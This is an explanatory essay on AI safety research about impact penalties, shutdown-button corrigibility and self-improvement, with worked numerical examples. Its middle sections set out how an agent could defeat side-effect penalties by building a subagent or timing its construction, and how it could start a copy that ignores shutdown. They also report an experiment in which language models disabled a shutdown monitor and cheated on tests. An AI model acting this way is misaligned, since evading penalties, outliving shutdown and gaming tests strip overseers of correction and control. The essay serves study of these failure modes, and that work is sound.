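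Building the rule into the model itself is harder. In a Forethought newsletter discussion about training AIs to be risk-averse, one participant called training a quantilizer an open problem. *Quantilization*, an entry in the wiki of the forum LessWrong, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a design anyone could build.

Developers often penalize a chat model for drifting from the original model while they train it on human ratings. The usual penalty, called the KL divergence, is the average, over the new model's outputs, of the logarithm of how much more likely each output has become. A quantilizer with q = 1% has a KL divergence of about 4.6 and could raise the probability of a one-in-a-million action only to 0.01%. A model with the same KL divergence could raise it to about 38% while changing the probabilities of other actions much less.

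## Does a penalty on side effects still work when the AI can build a subagent?

A quantilizer gives little protection when ordinary plans already involve starting other optimizers. An impact penalty, which penalizes the agent for side effects, looks less exposed to this problem. If a subagent floods the workshop, a penalty that measures the flooding rises just as it would if the agent had caused it. But some penalties measure what the agent itself could do, and a subagent may flood the workshop without changing that.

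### Three ways to measure impact

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed an agent with the score

U = u − μR

Here u is the score for the job, R is the impact, and μ sets how much impact counts. Because u has an upper limit that the agent can easily get close to, and R has no limit, the agent can't make up for a huge impact by doing the job extremely well.

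To measure R, they compare the world in which the AI is running with a world in which it never started. They describe both worlds by a very large number of facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io, and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Armstrong calls this measure "twenty billion questions". If v stands for one complete set of answers, the impact is the largest change in the probability of any such set:

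R = max over v of | P(v, if the AI runs) − P(v, if it never started) |

Suppose R measures only the change in the probability that the Shanghai exchange closes higher tomorrow. If the probability is 50% without the AI and 51% with it, R is 0.01. If the AI takes over the exchange to pay for paint and the probability becomes 99%, R is 0.49. Effects that nobody could predict add little to R. For example, the AI might swing a close election by serving a voter apricots instead of biscuits, but when the AI chose the breakfast, its choice barely changed the probability of either result.

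In relative reachability, the penalty depends on which situations the agent can still bring about. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, defined it as

d = (1/N) × Σ max( R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0 )

In this formula, R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can get from the present state s to another state x, not impact as before. It is 1 if the agent is already there, shrinks by a factor such as 0.9 for every step needed, and is 0 if the agent can never get there. The comparison state is s′. The sum runs over all N states of the world, and the "max" means that only losses count. Suppose there are four states, two of which contain an intact vase and were one step away. If the agent breaks the vase and can no longer reach those two, the penalty is (0.9 + 0.9)/4 = 0.45, plus any losses in the other two.

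The third measure is attainable utility preservation, from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*. The builders give the agent a list of auxiliary goals, which it never actually pursues. For an action a in state s, the penalty is

Σ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |

Qᵢ(s, a) is the reward the agent could expect on auxiliary goal i if it took action a now and then pursued that goal as well as it could. ∅ stands for doing nothing. Turner and colleagues divide this sum by the agent's total ability if it does nothing, multiply the result by a weight λ, and subtract that from the reward for the job.

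The auxiliary goals can be random. Spilling paint hampers every goal that needs a clean floor, so an agent that protects its ability to pursue many goals will probably protect the one its builders had in mind. In one test, five random goals were enough to stop the agent from pushing a crate into a corner where nobody could retrieve it.

This penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that expects its operators to shut it down could hide to keep abilities it would otherwise lose, and a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage this.

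### What the agent's actions are compared with

Each measure needs a baseline, a state of the world to compare the present one with. The simplest is the starting state. Krakovna and colleagues tried it in a gridworld, a simulated world made of squares, where a conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi towards a hungry person. The agent's task was only to reach another square. Under both relative reachability and attainable utility preservation, it took the sushi off the belt, because eating the sushi would have changed the world from its starting state.

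The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing from the start. With this baseline, the agent leaves the sushi alone, since the person would have eaten it anyway. But in another gridworld, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. Under several versions of the penalty, it collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase breaks in the baseline.

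The stepwise inaction baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that step. The agent is penalized once for rescuing the vase, and the intact vase then becomes part of the baseline, so the agent has no reason to put it back. With this baseline, both measures passed the sushi, vase and crate tests. To catch delayed effects, such as putting a vase on a belt that will later drop it, the calculation uses rollouts. These project what would happen after acting and after doing nothing, assuming the agent does nothing further in either case.

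Krakovna later stopped favouring the stepwise version and explained why on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk research. An agent that goes shopping has to open the front door. At the next step, the baseline is a house with the door left open, including any damage from wind or burglars, so closing the door counts as a deviation. She leaned towards something closer to the plain inaction baseline but had no full answer.

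### Whose abilities count

The "twenty billion questions" measure uses questions about the state of the world, so if a subagent takes over the Shanghai exchange, the probabilities of the answers shift just as they would if the agent had done it.

Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation depend on how well one particular agent could reach a state or achieve a goal. Armstrong calls such measures indexical because they refer to a particular agent, as the word "I" refers to its speaker. The agent's own abilities are a convenient proxy for its power, since an agent that becomes powerful can usually achieve many more goals. But a strong subagent that ignores the agent's orders may add nothing to what the agent itself can achieve.

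The obvious fix is for the penalty to count the subagent's abilities too, but that requires a definition of a subagent. Armstrong's example is a boulder that rolls past a button. The boulder can't turn towards the button because of its momentum, and a robot with a fixed program can't turn because of its program. It is hard to justify asking what would happen if the robot decided to turn but not asking the same about the boulder.

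### Armstrong's subagent

*Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful* (2020) contains Armstrong's first example, in which a robot earns a reward when any robot presses a blue button at the far end of a long corridor. The corridor has alcoves with glowing squares, and a robot that steps on a square gains the permanent ability to teleport anywhere, which represents becoming very powerful. The single auxiliary goal is to stand on a red button that only a teleporting robot can reach. Moving towards an alcove therefore raises the score the robot could attain on that goal, and moving away lowers it. If the penalty is heavy enough, the robot zigzags down the corridor and always stays two moves from the nearest alcove, as its builders intended.

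Now suppose some robot parts are within the robot's reach. The robot builds a subagent while keeping its distance of two moves. Its own best route to the red button is still to walk to an alcove, so its attainable score doesn't change and building incurs no penalty. It then does nothing forever, which also incurs no penalty under the stepwise baseline, because the penalty compares doing nothing with doing nothing. The subagent walks straight into an alcove, teleports to the blue button and earns the reward.

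A real subagent would normally affect the agent's ability to pursue the auxiliary goals, either by helping or by getting in the way. In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020), Armstrong gives a more general recipe in which the agent writes the subagent's program to cancel this effect. The program has two branches:

- If the agent starts to pursue an auxiliary goal, help or hinder it just enough that it does as well as it would have done without you. (Taking yourself apart is one way to do this.)
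- Otherwise, do whatever best serves the real goal.

The penalty formula assumes that the agent pursues an auxiliary goal from the next step on, so the calculation always follows the first branch. In that branch, Qᵢ(s, build) equals Qᵢ(s, ∅) for every auxiliary goal, so the penalty for building is zero. But the agent never actually pursues an auxiliary goal, so the subagent always follows the second branch.

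A finished robot that the agent could still reprogram would increase the agent's abilities, so the agent writes the program first, makes it hard to change, and adds the legs last. The subagent must also be able to tell what the agent is doing. A commenter objected that this is circular, because the agent's best action depends on the subagent's response and the response depends on which action is best. Armstrong answered that a fixed signal is enough. For example, the subagent can treat any move that isn't towards the red button as proof that the agent isn't pursuing that goal.

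Rollouts partly constrain the subagent. If they assume that the agent does nothing, the subagent can't distinguish the imagined agent from the real one, which also does nothing, so it has to stay roughly within the limits of the inaction baseline. If the rollouts assume any other behaviour, the subagent can use the difference to tell the two apart and escape the limits completely.

### What it costs to build and what it costs to do the job

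A small invented example shows why the agent would prefer to delegate. The car to be painted stands near a cabinet of master keys, and the only auxiliary goal is to reach that cabinet. Reaching it is worth 1, multiplied by 0.9 for each turn it takes. The agent's ability is therefore 0.9¹⁰ = 0.349 at the paint store, which is 10 turns from the cabinet, and 0.9⁶ = 0.531 at the car, which is 6 turns away. Each painted car is worth 1, the penalty has a weight of 3, and the baseline is stepwise. For simplicity, the example omits the scaling term and any discount on the painting reward.

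If the agent paints the car itself, it walks four steps towards the cabinet and four steps back for more paint. Its ability rises by 0.183 and then falls by 0.183. The penalty counts both changes, so it comes to 3 × 0.366, or about 1.10. That is more than the car is worth, so the agent stays at home.

Suppose instead that the AI builds a subagent clumsily, taking one step towards the cabinet to pick up a part. This raises the AI's ability from 0.349 to 0.387 and incurs a penalty of 3 × 0.039, or about 0.12. The AI then stands still, with no further penalty, while the subagent paints.

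| | Penalty for 1 car | Net score for 1 car | Penalty for 100 cars | Net score for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent paints | 1.10 | −0.10 | 110 | −10 |
| A subagent paints | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 99.88 |

The penalty for direct work grows with the amount of work, but the agent incurs the penalty for building a subagent only once. The building penalty would stay at 0.12 even if the subagent also emptied the cabinet and copied every key. Raising the weight doesn't solve this, since it discourages the agent's own work far more than it discourages building. At a weight of 25, the clumsy construction would incur a penalty of 0.97 and still be worthwhile for a single car, whereas painting by hand would incur a penalty of about 9.

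### Which penalties survive

Under the plain inaction baseline, the agent can't cancel its penalty by standing still, because that baseline is a world where no subagent exists. Armstrong found that the outcome then depends on whether the penalty counts gains or losses in ability.

A penalty on gains in the agent's ability mostly fails. The agent would be penalized for walking past the red button, but the subagent can do so without triggering the penalty because the agent stays far away. This works only if the agent can't control the subagent. If the subagent obeyed when the agent shouted "go south!", the agent could get the button pressed in one turn, and its measured ability would rise. So the penalty gives the agent a reason to build a subagent that doesn't take its orders, which is close to the opposite of what the builders wanted.

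The subagent still can't simply stop on the red button, because the agent would then best get that reward by waiting, and the agent's attainable score would rise as the subagent came closer. Armstrong describes this as a change from forbidding the power to do something to forbidding only the act.

A penalty on losses holds up better. If there is only one set of legs and the agent gives them to the subagent, the agent can no longer reach the button, and its measured ability drops. It can avoid this only by keeping the subagent under its orders. To evade a penalty on both gains and losses, the agent needs a subagent that obeys in some respects but never makes the agent more able than the baseline. Armstrong compared this to a person who keeps very little cash but always carries a bank card. He thought a clever agent could usually arrange this, partly because the penalty only has to be lower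 than that of other useful plans, not zero.

His findings for the three measures were as follows.

| Penalty | Can the agent build a subagent without penalty? | Does the subagent defeat the penalty, stepwise baseline? | Does it do so, inaction baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty billion questions | Yes | Yes | No |
| Relative reachability (losses only) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Attainable utility preservation (gains and losses) | Probably | Yes | Mostly |

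Under the twenty billion questions penalty, the agent can build a subagent but has little reason to. The penalty counts the subagent's changes to the listed facts as if the agent had made them itself. The agent might send a subagent somewhere that the facts don't cover, but it would have the same reason to go there itself. The original version, which compares against an AI that never started, is therefore the least vulnerable to subagents of the three.

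Armstrong and Levinstein feared that in many cases no value of μ, the weight on the penalty, would be both safe and useful, because even the news that an AI had done something could change the world a great deal. The AI also calculates the penalty, R, from its own probability estimates, so a self-modification that changed those estimates could change the penalty. They argued that an AI committed to low impact would make sure its later versions were too, but they didn't find this argument fully reassuring.

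For relative reachability, keeping the agent's loss small also keeps the loss small for the agent and a cooperating subagent together, because the pair can reach at least as much as the agent can with the subagent's program fixed. Suppose the baseline ability to reach some state is 0.35, the agent's present ability is 0.30, and the pair's is 0.33. The agent's loss is 0.05 and the pair's is only 0.02. For the same reason, keeping the agent's gain small does not limit the pair's gain. The agent's ability may be exactly 0.35, a gain of zero, while the pair's is 0.95.

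But this protects only the options of the two machines. A subagent could lock every door in a building and give the agent the keys on request. The agent's reachability would hardly change, although everyone else had lost access. Even without a subagent, the measure does not limit power. In an experiment by Krakovna and colleagues with the inaction baseline, agents penalized only for losses disabled their off switch, while agents penalized for both gains and losses left it working. Penalizing only losses resists subagents better, but it gives up this protection.

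### Turner's revision

Turner's first response to the teleporter example was to call the problem "the primary remaining open challenge in impact measurement". A month later, he proposed a new penalty. He reasoned that an agent seeks power in order to do better at its own job, so the builders should measure its ability to do that job and drop the auxiliary goals. If V is the most reward for the job that the agent could expect from a given point on, the revised penalty for an action a is

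λ × max( V after a − V after doing nothing, 0 ) / ( V now − Q(now, ∅) )

The penalty counts only gains in the agent's ability and leaves out the reward the agent collects immediately, so that the agent can still work. It is divided by how much the agent would lose by pausing for one step, which keeps the penalty large even when the agent is already so capable that its ability barely changes in absolute terms.

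This blocks the simplest form of the trick. The subagent could get around the old penalty by holding the agent's ability on the red-button goal steady while it worked on something else. To get around the new one, it would have to hold steady the agent's ability to get the job done, which would seem to defeat the subagent's own purpose.

Armstrong replied with a timing trick, based on a problem that a commenter called Ofer had first pointed out. Suppose the agent can finish the subagent in 5 turns, or in 6 if it pauses once. Ordinarily, with the same discount of 0.9 per turn, continuing to build would be worth 0.9⁵ = 0.59 and pausing 0.9⁶ = 0.53, and the difference would count as a gain in ability. So the agent programs the subagent to wait one turn if it is ready after 5 turns and to start at once if it is ready after 6. The subagent then starts work after 6 turns either way, so both options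 are worth 0.53 and the penalty is zero. Once the subagent exists, the agent does nothing and incurs no penalty, as before.

Turner's rule tells the agent to do nothing when pausing is exactly as good as its best option, because the denominator is then zero. But Armstrong assumed only that building is close to the best option. If some other action is slightly better, the denominator is above zero while the gain from building is still zero, so the rule doesn't apply.

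Armstrong also argued that subagents are only the clearest illustration of a wider flaw. These penalties depend on what the agent could do in future, so it can lower them by restricting its own future actions. A robot that makes itself unable to turn while walking can pass close to the red button without increasing its measured ability. Banning subagents would therefore not fix the penalty if the agent could still modify itself, or even just limit its own options.

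Turner basically agreed, but he didn't think the flaw was fatal. Critics had said several times before that his approach had failed, and he had usually found a design change that solved the problem. None of his other changes had fixed this one, which he took as evidence, though not strong evidence, that it was harder.

Other critics objected that the revised penalty, which applies to the agent's ability to do its own job, no longer discourages it from breaking a vase that has nothing to do with the job. One critic also asked for evidence that some weight λ would lead the agent to put a strawberry on a plate without taking over the world, fearing that it would do nothing at high weights and take over at low ones. Turner had checked the formula in one small gridworld with an off switch. The earlier agent, which had no model of its world, disabled the switch at weights up to 1, while the revised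 agent did so only at weights up to 0.125. The revised agent therefore accepted correction over a wider range of weights, but the test involved no subagent.

### Tests so far

No experiment appears to have let an agent under one of these penalties build a subagent, so both Armstrong's construction and Turner's answer rest on argument alone. In the 2019 gridworlds, the agent could move in four directions or stand still, and it affected objects only by touching them. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledged that exact relative reachability is impractical in more complex environments because it requires comparing every pair of states.

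Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, extended attainable utility preservation to larger, randomly generated worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which cells live or die by simple rules. A single random auxiliary goal was enough for the agent to finish its task while avoiding many side effects. But *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) argues that impact measures remain limited to relatively simple environments, because they require the agent to observe the state of the world and advanced agents work in settings that nobody can fully observe.

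Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, offers a proof instead of an experiment. His design ranks five objectives, with low impact, measured by a form of attainable utility preservation, fourth and the task itself last. He claims that the probability of a safety violation stays bounded even for agents that create other agents, provided that the system learns each objective accurately enough and plans nearly optimally. Whether this solves Armstrong's problem depends largely on whether a learned measure of impact would register a subagent built to leave that measure unchanged.

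*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) is the closest test with present systems. It applies a penalty of this type to language-model agents but calculates it from outside overseers' scores instead of the agent's own abilities. This removes the indexical measure, and an overseer might object to a suspicious subagent when the agent proposes to start it. But the penalty still compares each action with a cautious default, such as doing nothing, and the default itself is not penalized. If the overseers let a subagent through, the agent could stand by without penalty while the subagent worked.

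## Will a system's subagents and successors also shut down when told?

Under an impact penalty, an agent may gain by doing nothing itself while a subagent does the work. If that work goes wrong, an off switch that stops only the first agent leaves the subagent running. The switch is useful only if it also stops whatever the agent has built or started.

### Five requirements for a shutdown button

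Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, studied a simplified version of this problem. Their agent has a shutdown button, and they looked for a score that would make it behave well towards the button. They didn't expect anyone to fit real machines with it, because the button stands for human correction in general. The score has to meet five requirements:

- The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
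- It has no incentive to prevent the button from being pressed.
- It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
- It has an incentive to build subagents and successors only insofar as these also obey shutdown commands.
- Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

Without the requirement about subagents, an agent could meet all the other requirements and still escape control. It could start a copy of itself on another computer, then shut down as soon as someone pressed the button, while the copy carried on with the job.

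If an agent can edit its own code, programming it to stop when someone presses a shutdown button isn't enough. Arbital's *Utility indifference* gives the example of an agent that searches for ways to make paperclips. If it understands that the shutdown function will lead to fewer paperclips, it has a reason to delete the function, and perhaps to hide the deletion. So the shutdown behaviour has to be part of what the agent wants. Only then would it restore a missing shutdown function and build one into its subagents.

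### Making the agent indifferent to the button

Soares and colleagues gave the agent two goals, a normal one, U_N, and a shutdown goal, U_S, which scores highest when everything stops safely. The simplest combination uses U_N if nobody presses the shutdown button and U_S if somebody does, but the agent then tries to bring about whichever case scores higher. Suppose finishing the job scores 0.9, shutting down scores 0, and the chance of a press is 50%. The agent's expected score is 0.45 if it leaves the button alone, and 0.8 if it can block the button at a penalty of 0.1. If shutting down scores 5 instead, the agent does better when someone presses the button, and might do something alarming to get it pressed.

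*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) proposed a way around this. In its scenario, a person has a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy the AI if it misbehaves. A clever AI would try to take control of the detonator or the person, but an AI that didn't care whether the explosion happened would have no reason to.

In the 2015 version of the idea, the agent takes an action a, then learns whether someone has pressed the button, and then acts again. It scores U_N if nobody has pressed the button. If somebody has, it scores U_S + f(a), where

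f(a) = E(U_N, if not pressed, after a) − E(U_S, if pressed, after a)

The first term compensates the agent for the utility it would have gained by carrying on. The second subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. Carrying on and shutting down therefore have the same expected utility, so the agent won't give up anything to change the chance of a press. Once someone presses the button, f(a) is fixed, so the agent maximizes its utility by pursuing U_S, and it shuts down.

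### A copy started before the press

Suppose an agent is painting a car and is 90% sure that someone will switch it off before it finishes. If left alone, it would finish with probability 0.9. It can first start a copy of itself on another computer. An ordinary maximiser that cares only about the car would do this, because a copy that ignores the shutdown button might raise the chance of success from 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 to 0.95.

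Utility indifference removes this motive. The agent rates each action by what the job would be worth if nobody pressed the button, so it has no reason to guard against being switched off. If the copy would make no difference when nobody presses the button, and takes some effort to start, the agent doesn't start it.

But a second painter often helps even if nobody presses the button. Suppose a copy that ignores the button raises the chance of success from 0.90 to 0.95, and a copy that obeys the button raises it only to 0.94, because the agent loses a little time writing the shutdown code. Let U_S be 0 if everything stops and −1,000 if anything keeps painting.

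| Action before the press | Job score if not pressed | Shutdown score if pressed | Correction f | Total if pressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start no copy | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Start a copy that obeys the button | 0.94 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Start a copy that ignores the button | 0.95 | −1,000 | 1,000.95 | 0.95 |

The agent starts the copy that ignores the button because the correction gives back the 1,000 points the agent loses. If the builders raised the penalty to a million, the correction would rise by the same amount. Soares and colleagues proved in general that the agent accepts any loss in the shutdown case, however large, in exchange for even the smallest gain for the job. In their example, an agent writing the software for heavy machinery on a building site won't spend even a moment making the machines stop on command.

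When someone presses the button, the agent pursues U_S and would do whatever it still could to stop the copy. But before then, it had no reason to make sure it would be able to.

Without the correction, the agent would avoid the disobedient copy, because that copy would lose it about 900 points on average, but it would again have a reason to block the button. The correction prevents tampering by making the agent act as if nobody will press the button, and such an agent has no use for a copy that obeys the button. Soares and colleagues therefore saw a tension between the requirement about subagents and the requirement to pursue the normal goal otherwise. They couldn't say how much time and effort an agent should spend on keeping its subagents obedient. "At all costs" would be a bad answer, because the agent might then use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still be shut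 down.

Self-modification raises the same difficulty. The agent would accept a successor that keeps the shutdown behaviour, but it would drop the behaviour for the slightest gain, so utility indifference is reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable. According to Soares and colleagues, Armstrong's original version avoids this failure but leads the agent to act on false beliefs and take bad gambles. Arbital describes a dilemma for that version. If the correction changes as the agent's prospects change, the agent disapproves of the correction its later self will use. If the agent takes those changes into account in advance, the correction grows to offset any harm to the shutdown goal, and the agent stops caring about shutdown.

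The 2015 correction also gives the agent a reason to press its own shutdown button. Suppose it scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5 on average. The agent could instead build a small arm that presses the button on tails. The button would then stay unpressed only if the coin landed heads, so the agent rates this plan at 10, as if the arm could prevent tails. An agent that couldn't reach its button might instead commit to doing something destructive after bad luck, so that the programmers would press the button.

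### What has to stop

Even with a good way to combine the two goals, the shutdown goal would still have to cover everything the agent has started. On the building site, stopping every machine at once could endanger people nearby, while dismantling what the agent has built could require part of it to keep running for days.

In *Shutdown problem*, Yudkowsky (2016) wanted a shutdown goal that the agent could best achieve by suspending itself safely. He wrote that a hidden copy could spoil this by continuing to pursue the old goal, or by using all the matter in the universe to make sure the original stays off, which is the cauldron problem again.

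Some learning agents accept interruption without any special score. In 2016, Laurent Orseau and Armstrong showed that a standard method called Q-learning, which estimates the value of a situation from the best next step, doesn't teach an agent to avoid being interrupted. But their agents can't modify themselves or reason about being switched off. According to Arbital, these limits make them easy to interrupt, and a generally intelligent system probably wouldn't share them.

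### Pass it on, or have no wish to build

Yudkowsky later reworded the subagent requirement on Arbital so that a corrigible agent can meet it in either of two ways. It can be motivated to keep the whole system corrigible whenever it modifies itself, builds subagents, or moves part of its thinking to external systems, or it can have no preference for doing any of those things.

An agent of the first kind can use helpers, but it must recognise what counts as a subagent, judge whether that subagent will obey, and give something up to make it obey. Its builders must decide how much it should give up, a question that Soares and colleagues left open.

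An agent of the second kind needs none of these judgements and closely resembles the known-algorithm non-self-improving agent. Its developers have to remove any preference for building other agents. Even then, lacking the preference is weaker than a ban, because an indifferent agent may still build them, as a satisficer might build a maximiser. The wording covers moving thinking to external systems, so even sending a question to another AI would count.

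For a job that one agent can finish alone, the second design is simpler and relies less on the agent's judgement, but it doesn't help with jobs that need subagents. Yudkowsky also considered a stronger form, in which the agent prefers not to modify itself if that could make it incorrigible, and would rebuild a broken shutdown button. He left this out of the basic requirements because builders might prefer a passive AI to one that works towards its own shutdown.

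### Guarantees that leave subagents out

Some later work defines the problem more narrowly. The philosopher Elliott Thornley asks for agents that shut down when someone presses the button, don't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) covers any kind of shutdown request, not just a button press, and drops the ban on causing one, since an agent about to cause a catastrophe should perhaps encourage people to stop it. The paper doesn't address whether agents preserve safety measures, including in new subsystems, which it considers beyond its scope.

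Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between futures with the same time until shutdown. He proved that, given some further conditions, such an agent ignores how likely each length is when it compares plans. Suppose it might run for one hour or for ten, and it weighs the two cases equally whatever their real probabilities. It expects to score 0.2 in the short case and 0.9 in the long one, an average of 0.55. If the effort of disabling the off switch lowers both scores by 0.05, the average falls to 0.50. Disabling the switch would make the ten-hour run more likely, but the agent ignores that, so it leaves the switch alone.

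The theorem concerns the agent's own shutdown and assumes nothing about its subagents. Whether the agent would start a copy to outlast it depends on how the builders score the future. In Thornley's model, a future ends when the agent shuts down. If the score ends there too, a copy that paints the car afterwards adds nothing to it. If the score counts a car painted later, the agent can compare two futures that end after one hour, one with a copy and one without. Because these futures have the same length, the agent may prefer the one with the copy.

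When a reader asked about this kind of training, a respondent conceded that it is hard to ensure that agents always prefer to create subagents that can be shut down. The respondent also noted that artificial agents can make perfect copies of themselves. A perfect copy would have the same lack of preference about how long it runs, so it would have no more reason than the original to resist shutdown. This argument doesn't cover subagents of a different design.

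*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) models the problem as a "shutdown game" between an AI and a human overseer. The model is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, and it marks some events as decisions and others as things a player cares about. According to Carey's summary in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024), the AI is guaranteed not to harm the overseer if it shuts down when told (obedience), shutting down does no harm (caution), and the overseer asks for shutdown when it would help (vigilance).

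Carey knew that an AI might copy itself and so keep influencing the world after shutdown. In the game, this is a failure of caution, because the copy's actions are among the consequences of what the AI did before it stopped. An advantage is that nobody has to define a subagent, since any harm counts, whatever causes it. But the theorem assumes caution, so builders would still need a way to make an AI care about what it leaves running. The guarantee also concerns harm rather than control, so a harmless copy that ignored every order seems compatible with it.

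### Building obedience into the goal

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, thinks aiming for a passive agent is a dead end. He proposes training an AI to be corrigible, with the sole ultimate aim of keeping the people responsible for it informed and free to correct it or switch it off. He accepts that an agent is corrigible only if it preserves corrigibility in its successors. His proposal avoids the tension that Soares and colleagues found, because the agent has no separate normal goal. Skipping the shutdown code to gain 0.01 on the car would be pointless, since the agent paints the car only because people want it painted.

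In an interview with Wilbin, Harms argued that any grander preference about the world, even one people agree with, would become distorted as an AI repeatedly improved itself. No AI company was working on his design, which rests on argument rather than proof and assumes that training can produce this one aim and no others.

Paul Christiano is more optimistic about small errors. He expects a sufficiently corrigible agent to become more corrigible over time, so builders wouldn't have to get corrigibility exactly right at the start. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* describes an exponential decay that suggests the opposite. The outcome probably depends on whether people notice and correct errors faster than new ones appear.

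Harms's design may also fit poorly with a bounded task. One defender of the idea argued that an agent can always use spare time, money or computing power to be slightly more transparent or cautious. If so, corrigibility is an open-ended goal, and an agent that maximises it could keep checking its subagents forever.

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, keeps the normal goal and changes how the agent earns its reward. The builders first let the agent refuse shutdown orders at no cost, so that it has no reason to spend effort on blocking them in other ways. For each action it then earns

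(predicted value of the action if it refused any order) + (a small bonus if it actually accepts)

The agent receives this reward as soon as it chooses, and it maximizes only its next reward. Refusing gains it nothing, so it does the job as before and accepts the order.

To cover subagents, Hudson calculates the predicted value as if the agent could also refuse orders on behalf of everything it creates. The chance that someone might switch off an obedient helper then doesn't make it less valuable than a disobedient one. The builders also subtract a penalty for any action that creates an agent without these properties, and the penalty must be larger than the gap between the best and worst available actions. In the painting example, the job scores run from 0.90 to 0.95, so a penalty of 0.06 is enough. The copy that ignores the button drops to 0.89, and the agent starts the obedient copy, worth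 0.94. Hudson proved that every later generation inherits the resulting goal, and that it doesn't reduce performance compared with the penalised goal as long as nobody sends an order.

The proof assumes that the builders already have a list of the actions that create disobedient agents. Hudson left the full definition of these actions to later work and suggested that, for now, the list could be actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal. Such a list would miss most of what language-model agents do, since they can start a subagent by sending instructions to an already trained model.

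Soares and colleagues had rejected the general idea of penalising an agent for building others without shutdown buttons, because an agent that still gains from a disobedient helper has a reason to search for one that the penalty's definition misses. They compared such a penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. Hudson's method removes one reason to want a disobedient helper, because the reward no longer depends on whether someone might switch the helper off. The agent would still prefer a disobedient helper that happened to need fewer resources or work faster, so the list would need to be complete.

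In the August 2026 version, Hudson also tested the method on three language models by describing the transformed goal in their instructions. The models had to solve coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and they were told that a monitor would shut them down if it detected that they intended to cheat. When their goal was to pass the tests and they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73% of the time. With the transformed goal, this fell to 1%. They still cheated about 92% of the time, so the change affected their resistance to shutdown rather than their honesty. None of the tests let an agent start another agent.

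### Checking a subagent before starting it

Nayebi's definition of corrigibility requires an agent to build only obedient helpers, which he calls "corrigible progeny" in a later workshop version (Nayebi 2026). To meet this requirement, the agent needs a way to tell which helpers will obey. Nayebi's guarantee assumes accurately learned objectives, so it doesn't apply to a helper that has come to pursue something else.

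Nayebi also proved that if an attacker has altered an agent in some unknown way, no general procedure can determine in every case whether the agent is still safe. The reason is similar to why no program can predict whether every other program will eventually stop. An agent considering an arbitrary program as its subagent would face the same obstacle, because whether the program will ever ignore a shutdown command depends on everything it might do, with no time limit.

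The question becomes answerable if the checker looks only a fixed number of steps ahead. For example, if a subagent runs for ten steps and can receive one of four inputs at each, there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible histories. If its responses are fixed, a checker can check them all for disobedience. Nayebi shows that the checker could also use a zero-knowledge proof to prove the result to an outsider without revealing how the system works inside.

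A check that covers a fixed number of steps suits small jobs with a definite end, because it can cover everything the subagent does. A ten-step check wouldn't cover a helper that the subagent starts on the ninth step and leaves running after the tenth, unless the checker follows that helper too.

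## When do learning, tool-building and code-writing count as self-improvement?

A known-algorithm non-self-improving agent needn't check whether its successors will obey, because it doesn't build any. But its builders would have to decide what counts as self-improvement, and ordinary work often involves things close to it. In Arbital's *Averting the convergent instrumental strategy of self-improvement*, Yudkowsky expected an AI to have a strong incentive to improve itself and to "do things neighboring to self-improvement", but he didn't say how to tell the two apart.

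### Eight ways to get better at fixing a bug

Suppose a library's catalogue program loses the record of what language some imported books are in, and someone tells a coding agent to fix it. The agent is a language model inside a scaffold, which is the code, prompts, tools and memory that let it act. According to *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025), critical steps in this job include finding the faulty code, writing a test that fails until the bug is fixed, and choosing the patch most likely to work. The agent could get better at the job in at least eight ways, listed roughly from mild to strong.

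1. It learns within the conversation. It tries a patch, sees the test fail, and tries another. When the job ends, it keeps nothing.
2. It saves notes. It records which folder holds the sample book records, so that it can find them next time.
3. It writes a script. The records are in MARC, a library format that is hard to read directly, so the agent writes a short program that prints their language fields.
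4. It saves a reusable skill. It stores the program with instructions and loads it whenever a later job involves library records.
5. It edits its own scaffold. It changes the program that runs it, so that it automatically tests every patch before submitting one.
6. It trains a small model. Some records never had a language, so the agent trains a classifier on the rest of the catalogue to guess the language from the title.
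7. It changes its own weights, the numbers inside a language model that training sets. It writes practice questions about the catalogue's code and trains itself on them.
8. It calls or builds a stronger model. It sends the bug to a more capable model and uses the answer, or it designs and trains such a model itself.

Researchers have already built AI systems that write their own tools or training data. *Live-SWE-agent* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug-fixing agent that starts with only a command line. After each step, a message prompts it to consider whether a new tool would help. While working on a real bug, it wrote a program for reading MARC records. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), a model writes its own training text. Given a passage, it is prompted to list the implications or rewrite the content as questions and answers. The model in *Test-Time Meta-Adaptation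 with Self-Synthesis* (2026) generates training data for the problem it is solving and updates itself while in use.

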